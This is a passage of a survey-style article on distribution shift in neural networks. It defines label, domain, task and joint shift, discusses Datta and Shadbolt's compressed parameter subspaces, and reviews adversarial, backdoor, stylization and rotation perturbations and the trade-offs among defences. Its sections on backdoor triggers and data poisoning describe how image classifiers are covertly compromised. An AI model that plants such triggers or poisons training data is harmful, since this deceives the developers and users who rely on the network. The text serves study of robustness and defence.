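# Robustness of neural networks to combined label, domain and task shift, and the choice of parameters at test time

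## What label shift, domain shift and task shift are

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data it is later used on. A neural network that reads chest X-rays may be trained on one hospital's archive and then used in another hospital with different patients, a different scanner and different diagnostic practices. Its accuracy usually falls. How far it falls, and what would fix it, depends on which of those things changed, so researchers classify shifts by which part of the data changes. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change. In domain shift, the appearance or origin of the inputs changes. In task shift, the classes themselves change. These terms are not fully settled, and "label shift" in particular has two mutually exclusive meanings.

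### The classifier and its two distributions

A classifier is a function f(θ; x) that takes an input x, such as an image, and returns a predicted label. In a neural network, the parameters θ are the weights, thousands to billions of numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into predictions. A parameter set is one complete assignment of values to the weights. Two networks with the same architecture but different parameter sets are different classifiers, so they may suit different data.

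Training looks for a parameter set with a low loss. The loss ℓ is a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Over n labelled examples, training minimises the average, or empirical risk:

R(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(θ; xᵢ), yᵢ)

Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, group the terms of this sum by class to get Σ_y p(y) R_y(θ), where p(y) is the share of class y in the training data and R_y(θ) is the average loss on that class. This sum can be low even when the loss on some classes is high. In their example, a ResNet-50, a standard image network, makes errors on about 24% of the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, but its error rate on some classes is as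 high as about 80%. If users mostly send pictures from those classes, the overall error rises towards 80%, although no single picture has become harder to classify.

Let p(x, y) be the source distribution, the distribution of inputs and labels on which the network trained, and q(x, y) the target distribution, which it meets in use. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines distribution shift as the case where the two differ. Training lowers the loss under p without reference to q. No method can succeed if q can be anything, so *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) begins by assuming that some part of p carries over to q unchanged. Label shift and covariate shift are both assumptions of this kind, and each specifies which part stays the same as well as which part changes.

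### Who has labels, and when

Methods for coping with shift also differ in what data the developer has at each stage. The table follows the distinctions in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (Xiao and Snoek, 2024). In the table, a "domain" is a single data distribution, such as that of the data from one hospital or camera.

| Setting | Data during training | What happens with target data afterwards |
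|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | Labelled source data | The model classifies inputs from the same distribution |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs | The model classifies target inputs without further change |
| Domain generalisation | Labelled source data, usually from several domains | The model classifies target inputs without further change |
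| Source-free domain adaptation | Labelled source data | The model first adapts to the whole unlabelled target set, then classifies |
| Test-time adaptation | Labelled source data | The model adapts to unlabelled inputs as they arrive, while it classifies them |

Domain generalisation uses the least information about the target domain. The developer sees no target data, so the method has to assume that some regularity holds across all domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) notes that the algorithms differ mainly in which regularity they assume and how they estimate it. Test-time adaptation also starts without target data, but it then receives target inputs, often only a few at a time.

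The developer has no target labels in any row. Researchers do have them, because they need them to score methods. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) reports that many supposedly unsupervised methods also use labelled target data to tune their settings. Oracle selection means picking the parameter set that scores best on the labelled test data. It shows how good the best available parameter set is, but a hospital cannot do it, because the scans that arrive after deployment are unlabelled.

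### Two ways to split the data

Any joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

p(x, y) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, which a classifier tries to estimate. In the second line, p(y) is the proportion of each class, and p(x|y) is how inputs are distributed within each class. Both lines are always true. The standard kinds of shift each assume that one factor in one of these lines changes while the other stays fixed.

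Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, p(x) ≠ q(x), but the probability of each label given an input does not, p(y|x) = q(y|x). For example, a clinic's patients may be older on average than they were years ago, while a given set of findings still leads to the same diagnosis with the same probability.

Label shift, in the standard sense, is a change in the class proportions while each class looks the same as before, so p(y) ≠ q(y) and p(x|y) = q(x|y). Suppose that half of the patients in the training data have a lung disease, and a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. A patient with the shadow is then ill with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05), or 90%. Some years later, only one patient in ten is ill. The disease itself looks the same, so the shadow still appears in 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, but a patient with the shadow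 is now ill with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. A network that learned to output 90% is now badly overconfident, even though every X-ray it receives is of a kind that appeared in training.

Lipton and colleagues give an example in the other direction. A pneumonia predictor is trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease, and in January it flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably higher still, because a classifier trained at the old rate underestimates the probability of disease in doubtful cases.

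When the disease is rarer, the share of X-rays with a shadow drops from 50% to 18%, so p(x) changes. The probability of disease given a shadow also changes, so p(y|x) is different too, and only p(x|y) stays the same.

Whether covariate shift or label shift is the better assumption depends on how the labels are produced. Lipton and colleagues favour label shift for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms, and the way a disease produces its symptoms should not depend on how many people have it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image before the labelling. Editing a photograph of a mole could change a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", but not the laboratory's finding on the biopsy, because the laboratory does not use the photograph. The better assumption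 for the same set of photographs may therefore depend on which label goes with them.

The two assumptions can also hold together, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows with the example of a deterministic label. If every picture has exactly one correct label, then p(y|x) is 1 or 0 whatever the class proportions are, so a change in the proportions satisfies both definitions. Much everyday object recognition comes close to this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids the overlap by reserving the term covariate shift for changes that also alter p(x|y).

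Concept shift is a change in the correct label for a given input, so that p(y|x) ≠ q(y|x). Xiao and Snoek add the condition that p(x) stays the same. For example, a medical society might revise its diagnostic rule so that a faint shadow on an X-ray is enough for a diagnosis that used to require a dark one. The distribution of X-rays stays the same, but the correct label for some of them changes. Castro and colleagues describe less formal cases, in which hospitals in one international project use slightly different grading scales, or trainees label the data in one place and senior radiologists in another. They see no clear solution without some assumption about how the labelling changed, and suggest that people may have to relabel or recalibrate at least some of the data.

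In domain shift, the inputs change in appearance or origin while the classes keep their meaning, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. This shift is harder to attribute to a single factor, so Castro and colleagues add a third variable z, the patient's actual anatomy, which the image x measures imperfectly. In their example, a network trained to outline brain tumours on scans from a 3-tesla research machine is then used on scans from ordinary 1.5-tesla machines, which changes the relation p(x|z) between anatomy and image. If the new patients are also younger, p(z) changes too, which is a separate problem with a different remedy.

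*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) groups scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations together as sources of covariate shift, in which p(y|x) stays fixed. But a change of scanner can change p(y|x). If the new scanner blurs small tumours until they resemble healthy tissue, a healthy-looking image is more likely to contain a tumour than before. If instead the new images differ so much that the old scanner could not have produced any of them, p(y|x) is unchanged only trivially, because no image occurs under both scanners. It seems better to define domain shift as a change in the appearance or origin of the inputs while the classes stay the same, and to check in each case whether p(y|x) has changed.

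### The two meanings of "label shift"

Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces*, define label shift as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays constant. Xiao and Snoek give the same conditions for concept shift. Datta and Shadbolt follow the notation of Pan and Yang's 2010 survey of transfer learning and call p(y|x) the label distribution, which is probably why they call a change in it label shift. In most of the literature, the label distribution is p(y).

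One might hope that the two definitions overlap enough for the difference not to matter. They do not. Take two classes, 0 and 1, and suppose that label shift in the standard sense has occurred, so that p(x|y) is the same before and after. Subtracting the old input distribution from the new one gives

q(x) − p(x) = [q(1) − p(1)] · [p(x|1) − p(x|0)]

where q(1) and p(1) are the new and old shares of class 1. The first bracket is not zero, because the class proportions have changed. The left side can therefore vanish for every x, as Datta and Shadbolt's definition requires, only if the second bracket does. That would mean that the two classes look exactly alike, and then no classifier could separate them in the first place.

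Label shift and task shift are easy to confuse. Diagnoses of the lung disease may become more common because the disease has spread (label shift) or because the society has loosened its diagnostic rule (task shift). Both raise p(y) and change p(y|x), but they need different remedies. If the disease has spread and its new frequency is known, Bayes' rule converts the network's old probabilities into correct new ones, a procedure that *Shift Happens* (2021) sets out. This correction doesn't work when the diagnostic rule has changed, so somebody has to supply new labels.

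The standard method for handling label shift also fails to detect a change of rule. Lipton and colleagues detect label shift by comparing the mix of labels that the network predicts on source data with the mix it predicts on target data. After a change of rule, the X-rays are the same as before, so the predictions are too, and the test detects nothing even though the network is wrong about every patient with a faint shadow.

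Datta and Shadbolt's experiments on label shift don't test label shift in the standard sense, because they don't vary how many images of each class the test set contains. They use backdoor attacks, in which a planted pattern triggers a wrong answer, adversarial attacks, in which small computed changes to an image do so, and random pixel changes. A good score is therefore evidence about tampering with images, and someone running a clinic during an epidemic can infer very little from it. The experiments also fit the paper's own definition only loosely, since a planted pattern does change the input, though the more detailed definition in the appendix requires only that the input change as little as possible while the label changes.

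Later work still uses these terms inconsistently. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses label shift in the standard sense but gives "conditional shift" as another name for concept shift, whereas Xiao and Snoek use that term for a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the standard formula for label shift but illustrates it with the arrival of a new class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines label shift as a change in labels with unchanged features, which is close to Datta and Shadbolt's definition, and places new classes under feature shift, its name for covariate shift. Label shift in the standard sense is also called "prior probability shift" and "target shift" (*Factorizable joint shift revisited*, 2026), and Castro and colleagues call it "prevalence shift". Readers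 of any result on label shift therefore need to check which factor the experimenters held fixed.

### Task shift and the two levels of labels

In all the cases so far, the list of classes stays the same. Task shift changes the list or what the classes on it consist of. CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs, illustrates the distinction because each picture has two labels. The fine label is one of 100 classes with 600 pictures each. The coarse label is one of 20 superclasses, each containing five of the fine classes. For instance, the aquatic mammals superclass contains beavers, dolphins, otters, seals and whales.

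Datta and Shadbolt build most of their tasks by taking one fine class from each of five superclasses. In one task, the network sorts pictures into aquatic mammals, fish, flowers, food containers, and fruit and vegetables, and the pictures include beavers, aquarium fish, orchids and apples. The next task has the same five labels, but the pictures now include dolphins, flatfish, poppies and mushrooms. This is task shift with shared labels, in which the fine labels change while the coarse labels stay the same. If a network was trained only on beavers as "aquatic mammals", whether it labels a dolphin correctly depends on whether it learned features that the two animals share.

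Task shift without shared labels replaces the coarse labels as well. The pictures now show clocks, bees, bears and bridges, and the correct labels are household electrical devices, insects, large carnivores and large man-made outdoor things. A network whose outputs stand for fish and flowers has no output for a bridge, so someone has to decide which class each output now stands for before measuring the network's accuracy. With five classes, random guessing gets 20% right, so a score is only meaningful if it is above 20%.

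### A hard case: the new subpopulation

If a class that used to contain only beavers now also contains dolphins, the new subpopulation is task shift by the description just given, but it also seems like domain shift. The classes keep their names and meanings, and only the images within one class look different.

The two levels of labels help here. Let k stand for the fine label. Since the fine label settles the coarse one, the appearance of a coarse class is a mixture:

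p(x|y) = Σ_k p(k|y) p(x|k)

where the sum runs over the fine classes k within y. There are two ways to change the left side. If the photographs of beavers give way to drawings of beavers, p(x|k) has changed. If the beavers give way to dolphins, p(k|y) has changed, while beavers and dolphins each look as they always did.

Someone who sees only coarse labels cannot make this distinction, and many researchers do not try to. Xiao and Snoek classify subpopulation problems as conditional shift, along with any other change in p(x|y) that leaves p(y) constant. BREEDS is a group of benchmarks whose broad classes consist of original ImageNet classes. Garg and colleagues include it in the same test suite as changes of artistic style and hospital.

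At the level of the fine classes, replacing beavers with dolphins is label shift in the standard sense: the proportions of these classes have changed, but p(x|k) has not. It is an extreme case, because the source data contained no dolphins. Lipton and colleagues require every target class to occur in the source as well. This requirement is needed because reweighting beavers cannot produce a dolphin. If the training pictures had included even a modest number of dolphins, this would have been an ordinary change of proportions, which anyone who had kept the fine labels could have corrected.

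So it is better to count a new subpopulation as a task shift, and to keep the term domain shift for cases in which the same fine categories look different, because the two need different remedies. Castro and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine. For a new scanner, they list routine corrections, such as resampling the images to a common resolution and normalising their brightness. For a disease that has begun to appear differently in the body, they see no correction without strong assumptions about the nature of the difference. Dolphins, as a new subpopulation, are like the altered disease, and adjusting the contrast of the images will not help.

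The distinction between domain shift and task shift is only as clear as the list of fine categories behind it. CIFAR-100 comes with such a list, but most real datasets do not, so someone has to judge whether beavers in snow are a separate category of beaver or the same category photographed in a different setting. One dataset that Garg and colleagues use, a collection of online comments for detecting abuse, has demographic subpopulations as its "domains". Comments about a group that was absent from training would be a task shift under the rule proposed here, but they are a domain shift under the benchmark's own naming. Both readings are defensible, so two studies that report on "domain shift" may have tested quite different things.

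### Where the question of choosing parameters comes from

In practice, the kinds of shift tend to occur together. Garg and colleagues point out that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed at the same time as the treatment protocols, the ages of the infected and the virus itself. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* that research in the preceding decade mostly studied shifts one at a time, and the defences mostly address one kind of shift too. For example, the training method of Zhang and colleagues prepares a single network for the worst class proportions within a set distance of the original ones, assuming that p(x|y) stays fixed. Defences can also interfere with each other. Datta and Shadbolt cite a 2020 study by Weng, Lee and Wu in which protecting networks against adversarial attacks made them more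 vulnerable to backdoors, and vice versa.

In 2022 they proposed covering many shifts with one region of parameter space. They train several networks on different shifts, penalise the distance between the networks' weights, and treat every weighted sum of those weights as a candidate. The candidates form a compressed parameter subspace, which may contain a suitable parameter set for whatever shift occurs. Test-time parameter selection is the problem of finding that set after deployment, using unlabelled inputs or a small sample of the new data.

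## Backdoor, adversarial, permutation, stylization and rotation perturbations as kinds of shift

Datta and Shadbolt test their subspace on five kinds of perturbation. They classify adversarial, backdoor and permutation perturbations as label shift, and rotation and stylization as domain shift. A picture of a frog still shows a frog after any of the five. The perturbations differ in who alters the images, at what stage, and with how much freedom, and a network that withstands one may fail on another.

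### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed so that a trained network misclassifies it. Researchers usually define "small" with a norm, a measure of the size of the change. Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023), in *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, write the set of allowed changes δ to an image x with d pixel values as

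Δ(x) = { δ : ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ }

where ε is the attacker's budget and the second condition keeps every pixel value valid. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel slightly. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of all the changes, which favours large changes to a few pixels. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length and lies between the two. On CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues set the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255, or eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale. The norm and the budget are part of the threat model, along with what the attacker knows about the network.

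Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst allowed version of each training image:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δ in Δ(xᵢ) of ℓ(f(θ; xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers usually approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back into the allowed set if it has left. The network then trains on the resulting image with the original label.

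The label yᵢ in this formula does not depend on δ, so the class proportions p(y) are fixed and the attacker changes only p(x|y), choosing the worst case for each image. Datta and Shadbolt also keep the true labels in their appendix, because the perturbations are small. Adhikarla and colleagues treat adversarial perturbation as a separate kind of distribution shift, which is less confusing than calling it label shift.

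An adversarial perturbation preserves an image's label only if its budget is small enough. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a bound on the norm defines a threat model but does not fully explain which images look alike to people. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 would let an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. Datta and Shadbolt report a budget of 0.4. If this is an ℓ∞ radius, it is about thirteen times the budget of Croce and colleagues, and some altered images may no longer have a clear label.

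Adversarial shift also differs from a change of scanner because its target distribution depends on the network. In Datta and Shadbolt's experiments, the attacker computes each perturbation from the defender's weights, so changing the parameters would change the perturbed images.

### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small share of the training images and associates it with one class. The trained network then predicts that class whenever the trigger appears and otherwise behaves normally. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2022) mentions a sticker that makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit. The sticker doesn't change the sign's true class, so the shift at test time is the trigger's appearance on images of other classes.

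The factor that differs between source and target depends on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker gives them false labels, so for images with the trigger, p(y|x) in the training data differs from the correct q(y|x). This partly supports Datta and Shadbolt's view that backdoors change p(y|x), but the false labels are in the source data, and the correct label of a test image does not change. In a clean-label attack, every label is correct, and the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the chosen class. Only the frequency of the trigger within each class then differs between training and use.

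Unlike an adversarial perturbation, a backdoor works only on networks trained on the poisoned data. Replacing the parameters with a set trained on clean data removes the backdoor completely, provided that such a set is available and known to be clean.

### Two meanings of permutation

In continual learning, where a network learns several tasks in sequence, a permutation is a fixed reshuffling of pixel positions applied to every image in a task. Each task uses a different reshuffling. The labels and class proportions stay the same, and the image loses no information because the reshuffling can be reversed. But a convolutional network builds its features from neighbouring pixels, which reshuffling separates, so a network trained on ordinary images should do little better than guess on reshuffled ones.

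Datta and Shadbolt describe their "random permutations" as in line with this practice, but they generate them with Random-BadNet, their own tool for backdoor triggers, which produces random pixel patterns and pairs them with random labels. The scores also suggest that the patterns were added to the images. A network trained with ordinary data augmentation classified 49.6% of the "permuted" images correctly, against 55.6% of clean ones, which would be very surprising if the pixels had changed places. The scoring must have used the true labels, because accuracy against random labels would be close to 10%.

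The results table lists permutation among the unseen shifts. This is only partly right for the subspace trained on backdoored images, because the same generator produces both the test patterns and the training triggers, so the test patterns are new examples of a familiar kind of perturbation. Some may not even be new, since the random seed for each pattern is its index, counted from 1, so the three training triggers may recur among the 100 test patterns. Three repeats would barely change the average, so the shared generator matters more. Familiarity doesn't guarantee a good score, however, since a baseline defence that also trained on patterns from Random-BadNet did worse on the permutations than ordinary data augmentation.

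The patterns were a new kind of perturbation for the subspaces trained on stylized or rotated images. None of these experiments tests images with shuffled pixels.

### Stylization

Stylization repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture. Datta and Shadbolt use adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), in which a neural network first converts both pictures into feature maps. Each map records how strongly some visual pattern occurs at each position. AdaIN then gives each map c of the photograph the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the corresponding map s of the painting:

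AdaIN(c, s) = σ(s) · (c − μ(c)) / σ(c) + μ(s)

A second network turns the result back into an image. Rescaling a map doesn't move its strong and weak positions, so the outlines mostly survive while colours and textures change. Datta and Shadbolt apply the style at half strength and use a different painting for each altered dataset. The true labels stay the same and p(x|y) changes. No attacker is needed, because the paintings stand in for the variety of cameras, places and artists that a network's inputs might come from.

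Stylized images represent only part of domain shift. *Delving Deep into the Generalization of Vision Transformers under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts shifts by the visual cues that remain intact. It classifies Stylized-ImageNet, an existing dataset made with AdaIN, as a texture shift, which preserves the object's shape and structure. Collections of drawings and other artworks, such as ImageNet-R and DomainNet, are style shifts, which change the shape as well. Noise and other camera faults are corruption shifts, which affect only the pixel level. A hospital's new scanner would often be closest to a corruption shift. Good accuracy on stylized photographs is therefore much stronger evidence of robustness to changed textures than to cartoons or new scanners.

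### Rotation, on average and at the worst angle

Rotation has the simplest structure of the five perturbations because a single number, the angle, describes it. Rotations form a group, so two in succession make another rotation, and rotating an image by −φ undoes a rotation by φ. Someone who knows the angle can therefore rotate the image back, with some blurring and lost corners, and use the original network. Stylization has no such simple inverse.

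Rotating a photographed object by any angle usually leaves its label unchanged, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. Experimenters therefore often restrict the range of angles. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) allows rotations of up to 30° and, on small images, translations of up to three pixels in each direction. Datta and Shadbolt use angles from the full circle. The first three training angles on their list are 90°, 0° and 270°, and they average the accuracy over 100 random test angles.

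An average is the right measure if the angle is a matter of chance, as when people hold their phones crookedly. If an attacker can turn the picture, the worst angle for each image matters:

average-case error = E over (x, y) and φ of 1[f(θ; T_φ x) ≠ y]

worst-case error = E over (x, y) of max over φ of 1[f(θ; T_φ x) ≠ y]

Here T_φ rotates the image by φ, and 1[·] is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 otherwise. In one of the 2017 experiments, about 10% of the digits that the network had originally classified correctly were misclassified at a fifth of the tested positions. Each such digit counts as 80% correct in the average but a complete failure in the worst case.

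The worst combination of rotation and translation is unusually easy to find, because only three numbers vary (one angle and two translation distances) and an experimenter can try a whole grid of them. Grid search is not feasible for an ℓ∞ attack, which can change thousands of pixel values. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that grid search over rotations and translations finds more errors than gradient-based attacks do, and that a finer grid of 7,500 combinations lowered accuracy only slightly further.

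At test time, all five perturbations change the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), but not the class proportions, p(y). Under the definitions used here, they are therefore closer to domain shift than to label shift.

| Perturbation | What changes | When | Who or what causes it | True label | Factor that moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Pixel values, by a small computed amount | Test | An attacker | Same, if the budget is small | Inputs within each class, in the worst way for the network in use |
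| Backdoor | A trigger appears in the image | Training and test | An attacker | Same at test; false in training if the attack is dirty-label | Training: labels of triggered images, or how often each class has the trigger. Test: inputs within each class |
| Permutation, in continual learning | The order of the pixels, identically for a whole task | Training and test | The experimenter | Same | Inputs within each class |
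| Permutation, in Datta and Shadbolt | Random pixel patterns in the image | Test | Chance | Same | Inputs within each class |
| Stylization | Textures and colours | Test, and training if the developer prepares for it | Chance | Same | Inputs within each class |
| Rotation | Orientation | Test, and training if the developer prepares for it | Chance or an attacker | Same, for most objects | Inputs within each class |

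### Why robustness to one perturbation need not carry over

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that for some data no network can resist both one type of small change and another.

The example has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η = α/√d for a constant α. The weak features are informative together, although each is almost useless alone.

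An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class. The same attacker can hardly move x₀ if d is large. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 has just enough to flip x₀ between +1 and −1, but shifting all the weak features by 2η would take a budget of 2ηd = 2α√d.

Inputs of class +1 after the ℓ∞ attack have the same distribution as inputs of class −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both groups, the strong feature is +1 with probability p₀ and the weak features have mean −η. Since the groups have opposite labels, any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Every classifier therefore has an average error of at least 1/2 over the two attacks, which is no better than a constant guess.

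The bound also limits test-time parameter selection, because a rule that picks a parameter set by examining the input is itself a classifier when combined with the networks it picks from. Collecting more unlabelled inputs would not help, because the mixture of both classes looks the same under either attack. The rule would need outside information about which attack is under way.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or translations. Suppose the features lie on a grid and a spatial attacker can move x₀ to any of N positions. A classifier that ignores those positions depends on the weak features, which ℓ∞ noise can reverse, while one that uses x₀ cannot determine where x₀ has moved. The average error is then at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), where N = 49 for translations of up to three pixels each way.

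Real images are much more complex than this, and Tramèr and Boneh note that such constructions need not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their experiments found a smaller conflict. They measured accuracy under the union of attacks, where an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every type. On CIFAR-10, networks trained against a single type reached 71.0% under ℓ∞ attacks and 66.2% under ℓ1 attacks, so without any conflict one network could reach at most 66.2% on the union. The best network trained on both types reached 61.1% on the union, and the network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks reached 16.4%.

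The results on the MNIST handwritten digits were worse. Networks trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together reached only about 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking. The networks had learned thresholds that left gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks without a gradient to follow. The defence therefore looked strong during training, but gradient-free attacks broke it.

Selecting the network by input helps in one of Tramèr and Boneh's cases, where the perturbation leaves a visible trace. Rotating a CIFAR-10 picture leaves black corners, so a simple rule could send pictures with black corners to the rotation-trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained one. They observe that this rule would achieve the best possible average accuracy, though not necessarily the best worst-case accuracy.

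### Adversarial training and backdoors

The evidence that adversarial and backdoor defences conflict comes mainly from experiments by Weng, Lee and Wu in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (2020). They trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on the same poisoned data, one normally and one with PGD adversarial training. The attack was clean-label, meaning that the 5% of training images that carried a trigger all came from the target class and were correctly labelled. They then measured how often the trigger made each network predict the target class.

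Adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 17.2% to 67.2% on MNIST, from 64.1% to 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.9% to 65.4% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it also raised accuracy under adversarial attacks from 0% to 48.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 90% to 79.3%. A defence with mathematical guarantees also raised the backdoor's success rate on MNIST, from 36.3% to 92.4%.

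Weng and colleagues explain this by the features the networks use. Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns that a small perturbation can erase, so the network relies on conspicuous ones instead. A trigger that always accompanies one class is both conspicuous and predictive. The meta-reviewer for NeurIPS 2020, which published the paper, found it more illuminating to say that robust networks tend to pick up triggers consistent with the class than to describe a general trade-off.

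Later results support the narrower description. Gao and colleagues call the 2020 findings incomplete because they leave out the effect of the perturbation budget. With local triggers on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training made the backdoor stronger as the budget grew to 12/255, but at 16/255 the attack's success rate fell close to zero. Clean accuracy at that budget was only about 70%. Training on slightly warped images gave the same protection with about 85% accuracy. Warping failed against a trigger blended into the whole image, but ℓ∞ training at just 4/255 cut that attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. Combining the two kinds of training reduced the average success rate over seven attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%.

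*A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) also reports the opposite of the 2020 result. In its experiments, the backdoor always succeeded after ordinary training on corrupted data, but in at most 5% of cases after adversarial training. The reason may be that the adversarially trained network failed to memorise the false labels. At a corruption level of 0.05, it misclassified 7% of the training examples, compared with 1% after ordinary training. The experiments of Weng and colleagues had no false labels, so whether adversarial training helps or harms seems to depend on how the poisoned examples are labelled, as well as on the trigger and the budget.

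### Where the trade-offs stand

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows conflicts that are less symmetric than those in the 2019 theorem. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) starts from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 network and measures how training against one of 21 attacks affects robustness to the others. Training against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks (which include natural corruptions), but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-bounded ones, so the order in which a developer adds defences may matter.

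Language models have a similar asymmetry. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rank documents and reward models, which score answers. Training against swapped or slightly altered words did not reliably protect them against inserted content. Training reward models against inserted content also helped against word swaps, without necessarily making them less effective on ordinary text.

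Image classifiers are still far less accurate under attacks in several norms than on clean data. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each input among several expert networks, reaches 39.65% accuracy under the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet-100, against 73.58% on clean images. On CIFAR-100 its union accuracy is 18.23%. In the same comparison, the method of *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reaches 35.84% and 15.21%, so the gain over seven years is three to four percentage points. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) also describes the gains from new training objectives, larger networks and ensembles as limited.

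The choice of measure can hide much of a network's vulnerability. A network that withstands attack A on 60% of images and attack B on 60% has an average accuracy of 60%, but its union accuracy, the share of images on which it withstands both, could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on whether the same images fail. *Auto-ART* (2026) found that, compared with the ℓ∞ accuracy of ten published robust networks, their average accuracy over several norms was 12.3 points lower and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. Papers also define "union" differently. *S2O* (2026) uses "union accuracy" in the sense above, which can never exceed the lowest single-norm accuracy, whereas *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores.

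Even union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses only one type of perturbation on each image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who splits the budget between two types, for instance by combining a half-sized rotation with half-strength ℓ∞ noise. On CIFAR-10, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered accuracy only slightly, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotations and translations lowered it more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST, although the networks had trained against both types.

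## Joint shift: how it is defined and why unlabelled data cannot identify it

Joint shift occurs when two or more kinds of shift affect the same test data. An attacker can cause it by combining a half-sized rotation with half-strength noise in one image. It can also occur without an attacker, as when a hospital buys a new scanner during an epidemic, so that its images look different and more of its patients are ill. Researchers have defined joint shift in several ways, and a network that copes with it under one definition may do badly under another.

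### Four definitions

Datta and Shadbolt build a shifted input by addition. They take inputs xᵢ from the source distribution and from other distributions, such as backdoored or stylized images, and form

x̂ = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

with each weight αᵢ between 0 and 1. The label is that of the input with the largest weight. They call the shift "disjoint" if there are two weights and "joint" if there are more. Only the number of weights counts, so a photograph blended with two stylized versions of itself is a joint shift by this definition, although only one kind of shift is present. A weighted sum of images also differs from a mixture in the statistical sense, where each image comes whole from one of the distributions.

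*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes each image by a list of attributes, one of which is the label. In dSprites, a dataset of simple drawn shapes, the label is the shape, and the other attributes include the colours of the shape and the background. An attribute may be correlated with the label in training but not in the test data, or some of its values may be rare in or missing from the training data. A concurrent shift combines at least two of these three problems, each on a different attribute. For example, every square in training might be red and every background orange or green, while the test images also include blue squares on purple backgrounds.

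Relaxed label shift, the setting of Garg and colleagues, lets the class proportions p(y) change freely but limits the change within each class:

max over y of D(p(x|y), q(x|y)) ≤ ε

where D is a distance between distributions. The maximum means that no class may change its appearance by more than ε. Garg and colleagues concede that a small ε is hard to verify from a finite sample.

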